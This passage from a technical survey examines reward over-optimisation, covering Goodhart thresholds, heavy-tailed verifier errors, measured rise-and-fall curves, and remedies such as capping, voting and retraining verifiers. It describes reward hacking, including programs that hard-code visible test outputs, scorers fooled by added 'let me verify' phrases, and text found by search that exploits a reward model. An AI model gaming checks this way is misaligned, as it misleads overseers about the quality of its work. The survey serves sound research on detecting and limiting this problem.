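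π* therefore gets worse as β falls only if the errors depend on quality. As 1/β rises, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance of q and r under the current distribution, by the same calculation that gave the rate for the average score. This covariance is the variance of q plus the covariance of q and e. Average quality starts to fall when e is so much larger on bad traces than on good ones that this sum becomes negative. In the example this happens at β = 0.31. Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar condition for picking from a batch with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and call the turning point the hacking threshold.

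They also state that under best-of-n and similar methods, average quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, whatever the measure of quality. For best-of-n, this is true when quality itself rises and falls only once as the score increases, but it isn't true for every measure of quality. If the top-scoring millionth of traces in the example were right after all, accuracy would drop to about 1 per cent at 10,000 samples and climb back to 63 per cent at a million.

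### Light and heavy tails

How often very large errors occur also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

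Suppose the verifier's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a change to the model raises the probability of traces with such errors to 10/t while keeping relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. For t = 10,000, these traces make up one response in 1,000, the average score rises by 15, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.02 nats. For t = 1,000,000, they make up one response in 100,000 and the average score still rises by 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require at least 112 nats. So the KL penalty hardly discourages the change, although true quality doesn't improve. The tilted distribution doesn't exist here because its normalizing constant Z is infinite at every temperature.

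Best-of-n selection also fails with these errors. If quality is normally distributed, the selected trace has an average quality of more than 0.4 with two samples, 0.17 with 10,000 and 0.04 with a million. A very high score nearly always comes from one very large error, so it is almost no evidence of quality.

Kwa and colleagues show that optimisation can raise quality without limit if the verifier's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Independence is a strong condition, and without it the result can fail. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the verifier makes errors only on traces with quality between −1 and 1, where the errors are normal with standard deviation 2. Traces scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those scoring above 4 average only 0.32. As the threshold rises further, average quality approaches 1 (the paper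 gives zero), so even unlimited selection improves quality little.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Starling model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Starling's results on random tokens were less clear. Because texts have limited length, a scorer's errors always have a maximum, and the tail's behaviour matters only over the range that optimisation can reach. Even with light tails, error and quality can depend on each other, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence probably caused the falls that Gao and colleagues had measured.

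### The first measurements

Human judgements were too expensive for a detailed study, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against the smaller reward models and measured true reward with the large one.

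True reward rose and then fell, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted

true reward = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

with different constants a and b in each case. They chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. It implies that best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the divergence at which true reward peaks. If the peak came at 19 samples, for example, the gain would be gone at about 8,100.

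Larger reward models and more labels reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, didn't make the peak come earlier, although a stronger model might seem better at finding the reward model's flaws. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs drifting away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model could keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that later work found the same rise and fall for direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model.

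### Evidence from reasoning tasks

In 2025, Faria and Smith saw best-of-n performance on GSM8K start to decline somewhere below 4,096 samples. With their general-purpose reward model, the decline started with fewer samples. Even so, best-of-1,024 averaged about 11 points more than a single response over five benchmarks, so over-optimisation had not cancelled the whole gain.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) study beam search, which keeps the k highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, where k is the beam width. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions from ten domains. When they scored solutions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model that wrote it, the best width was 1, so search gave no benefit at any width. When they used a process reward model with the same models and algorithm, the best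 width was at the high end of the range.

Their theory attributes the difference to the ratio of Δ, the average score advantage of correct paths, to σ, the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. The largest of k independent normal errors is roughly σ√(2 log k), so a wrong path is likely to outscore a correct one once k reaches about exp(Δ²/2σ²). This threshold is 1.6 when Δ = σ, 7 when Δ = 2σ and 90 when Δ = 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore make much wider searches worthwhile.

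Khalaf and colleagues tested summaries and chat, so their results are only indirect evidence about reasoning. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5 per cent. From about 50 samples onwards, sampling from the batch at a well-chosen temperature gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n. In another, they trained small reward models on preference labels, with 25 per cent noise in some runs, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When a reward model's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, it was best to sample from the base model without using the reward model.

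Performance need not fall at large budgets. In Huang and colleagues' MATH experiments, best-of-n with 8,192 samples still did far better than a single sample. Together, these studies suggest that the peak depends much more on the scorer than on the number of samples.

### Gaps in exact checkers

Exact checkers also make errors, most obviously when unit tests leave some cases out. With a pass/fail score, accuracy levels off instead of falling as the number of samples grows, because tilting and best-of-n don't change the relative probabilities of passing traces. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's programs are correct, and another 1 per cent pass only because they hard-code the expected outputs of the visible tests. Half of the passing programs are then correct at every n and β.

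Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer is least accurate on hard problems, where people have most reason to do it. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and one in 1,000 wrong answers. If the model is right 10 per cent of the time, 99 per cent of accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, only 9 per cent are.

Training can make accuracy fall instead of levelling off at the ceiling, because it can change the share of passing traces that are correct. For example, copying the expected outputs may pass the verifier on every problem, while a correct algorithm usually solves only a few, so training on every problem in a batch could push the shared weights towards copying.

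More tests help only if they cover something new. Hidden tests will catch a program that stores the answers to the visible ones, but no number of tests on non-empty input will catch a program that mishandles only empty input. Dughmi and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes the hidden tests, which is reasonable for measuring how much search is needed, but hidden tests can miss errors too.

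### Why a good ranking can have a bad slope

An earlier example showed that a tiny ripple in a score can reverse its slope while barely changing its ranking. Larger failures can come from features that always occur together in the training data. Suppose that in every sampled solution, the number of real checks equals the number of times the phrase "let me verify" appears. A scorer that counts the phrases ranks those solutions exactly as well as one that counts the checks. But adding the phrase raises its score, and a method that edits text can add the phrase without adding a check.

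Best-of-n is safer here as long as the phrases and the checks appear together in its samples. It can select a rare trace that contains the phrases without the checks, but it can raise that trace's probability at most n-fold. A gradient method that edits text or hidden states has no such limit. Reward models learn mostly from text that language models wrote, so training only weakly constrains their scores on unusual text, and constrains them even less on the blended tokens and altered hidden states that gradient methods pass through.

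Contrastive energy training addresses part of this problem. It lowers the energy of positive examples and raises the energy of negative ones, which are sampled from the distribution the energy currently defines. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, which trains a small scorer this way on top of a fixed language model. The positives are responses suited to the task, and the negatives can be earlier outputs of the combined system.

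How well training corrects the scorer depends heavily on where the negatives come from. In the opening example, only one base sample in 1,000 is a convincing wrong trace, but such traces make up 98 per cent of samples from π* at β = 0.1. Training on samples from π* would therefore expose the scorer's worst error almost immediately. However, the negatives must actually be wrong, or training will also penalise correct solutions. Training also corrects the scorer only in the regions that the sampler visits. Dai and Du note that adding separately trained energies can create spurious minima, which are low-energy points that aren't solutions, and that one response is to fine-tune the combined energy on complete solutions.

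The experiments so far don't establish that gradient methods exploit scorers more than sampling does. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search over tokens to find text that Starling would score too highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. A model that produced this text 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the original by about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 points on average, far less than selection could gain for the same divergence. A KL penalty would therefore easily exclude the text.

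The evidence doesn't settle whether methods that follow a verifier's gradient exploit its errors more than methods that use only its scores. Han and colleagues saw the clearest case of exploitation, a collapse on Game24 with an outdated critic, but the competing score-function method used the real checker instead of the critic. Johansson's latent planner failed in a similar way, but there was no sampling method to compare it with. In contrast, ∇-Reasoner used gradients through a reward model and slightly outperformed best-of-8, although its settings allowed only small changes. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning had similar true reward at equal measured reward, with a higher peak for reinforcement learning. However, their policy gradient used the reward only as a weight, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of following the reward model's gradient. A fair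 test would give both kinds of method the same flawed scorer and compare true quality at equal measured scores.

### Which remedies work

Dai and Du point out that raising the temperature β limits how far a flawed score can pull π* away from the base model. In the opening example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.31 increases accuracy from 2 to 89 per cent. Raising it further lowers accuracy, and the best value depends on errors that nobody has measured. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not increase the true reward at a given divergence, and in effect only stopped training earlier. They caution that this result could depend on the training settings.

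When errors are heavy-tailed, capping the score is more useful than raising β. In the opening example, a cap at 1 gives right traces and convincing wrong ones the same score, so right traces stay 400 times as common at every temperature. But the cap also removes any real distinctions among the best traces. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can cause bad behaviour in tasks whose true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as trading.

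Limiting n works when the peak is known. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the peak from traces that have both verifier scores and true quality ratings, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. A single limit won't suit every problem. In the example, the best n would fall from 12 to 3 if one trace in ten were convincing but wrong, instead of one in a thousand.

Using several verifiers helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose two verifiers each overrate one trace in 1,000, independently of each other, and the system uses the lower of their scores. Both would overrate only about one trace in a million, and a best-of-1,000 sample would contain such a trace less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But two verifiers trained on the same data may share most of their errors.

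Voting protects against rare errors even when the verifier's weights are fairly extreme. In the example, single samples from π* at β = 0.2 are right 72 per cent of the time, but a large weighted vote returns the right answer, because the right traces have more total weight than the convincing wrong ones. The vote stays right until β falls below 0.17. Voting can't help when the most common answer is wrong, and it needs answers that a program can compare.

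Fadeeva and colleagues combine voting with gentle guidance during generation. At each step, the language model proposes up to five continuations in turn, and the sampler accepts each with a probability based on estimates of whether the step is correct and whether the solution can still succeed. If it rejects all five, it falls back on an approximate method, a weighted choice among them. This happened at about 46 per cent of steps with their standard weighting. The method then takes a vote over several solutions produced this way. Across five benchmarks, it had higher average accuracy than beam search and weighted voting.

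When an exact checker is available, the learned score can be used just to set the order in which traces are checked, as in the method of Dughmi and colleagues. An overrated trace then wastes one check but never becomes the answer. Their efficiency guarantee assumes that a trace's chance of passing never falls as its score rises, and over-optimisation breaks this assumption.

Of these remedies, only retraining the verifier on what the sampler finds removes the verifier's errors. Best-of-1,000 returns a convincing wrong trace 63 per cent of the time, so labelling a few of its outputs would expose the errors. If convincing wrong traces occurred only once in 100,000 traces after retraining, accuracy at 1,000 samples would rise from 37 to 99 per cent.

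Gao and colleagues estimate that in reinforcement learning, k rounds of retraining raise the final true reward by b × d × log k, if the rounds divide the distance d equally and their formula applies to each round separately. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. They did not test the assumptions that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up. Under this estimate, retraining leaves the constant a unchanged, so it would not recover the quality lost to ordinary noise. Each round also needs new labels from a source more reliable than the verifier, and these are hardest to get on problems that people can't easily check.
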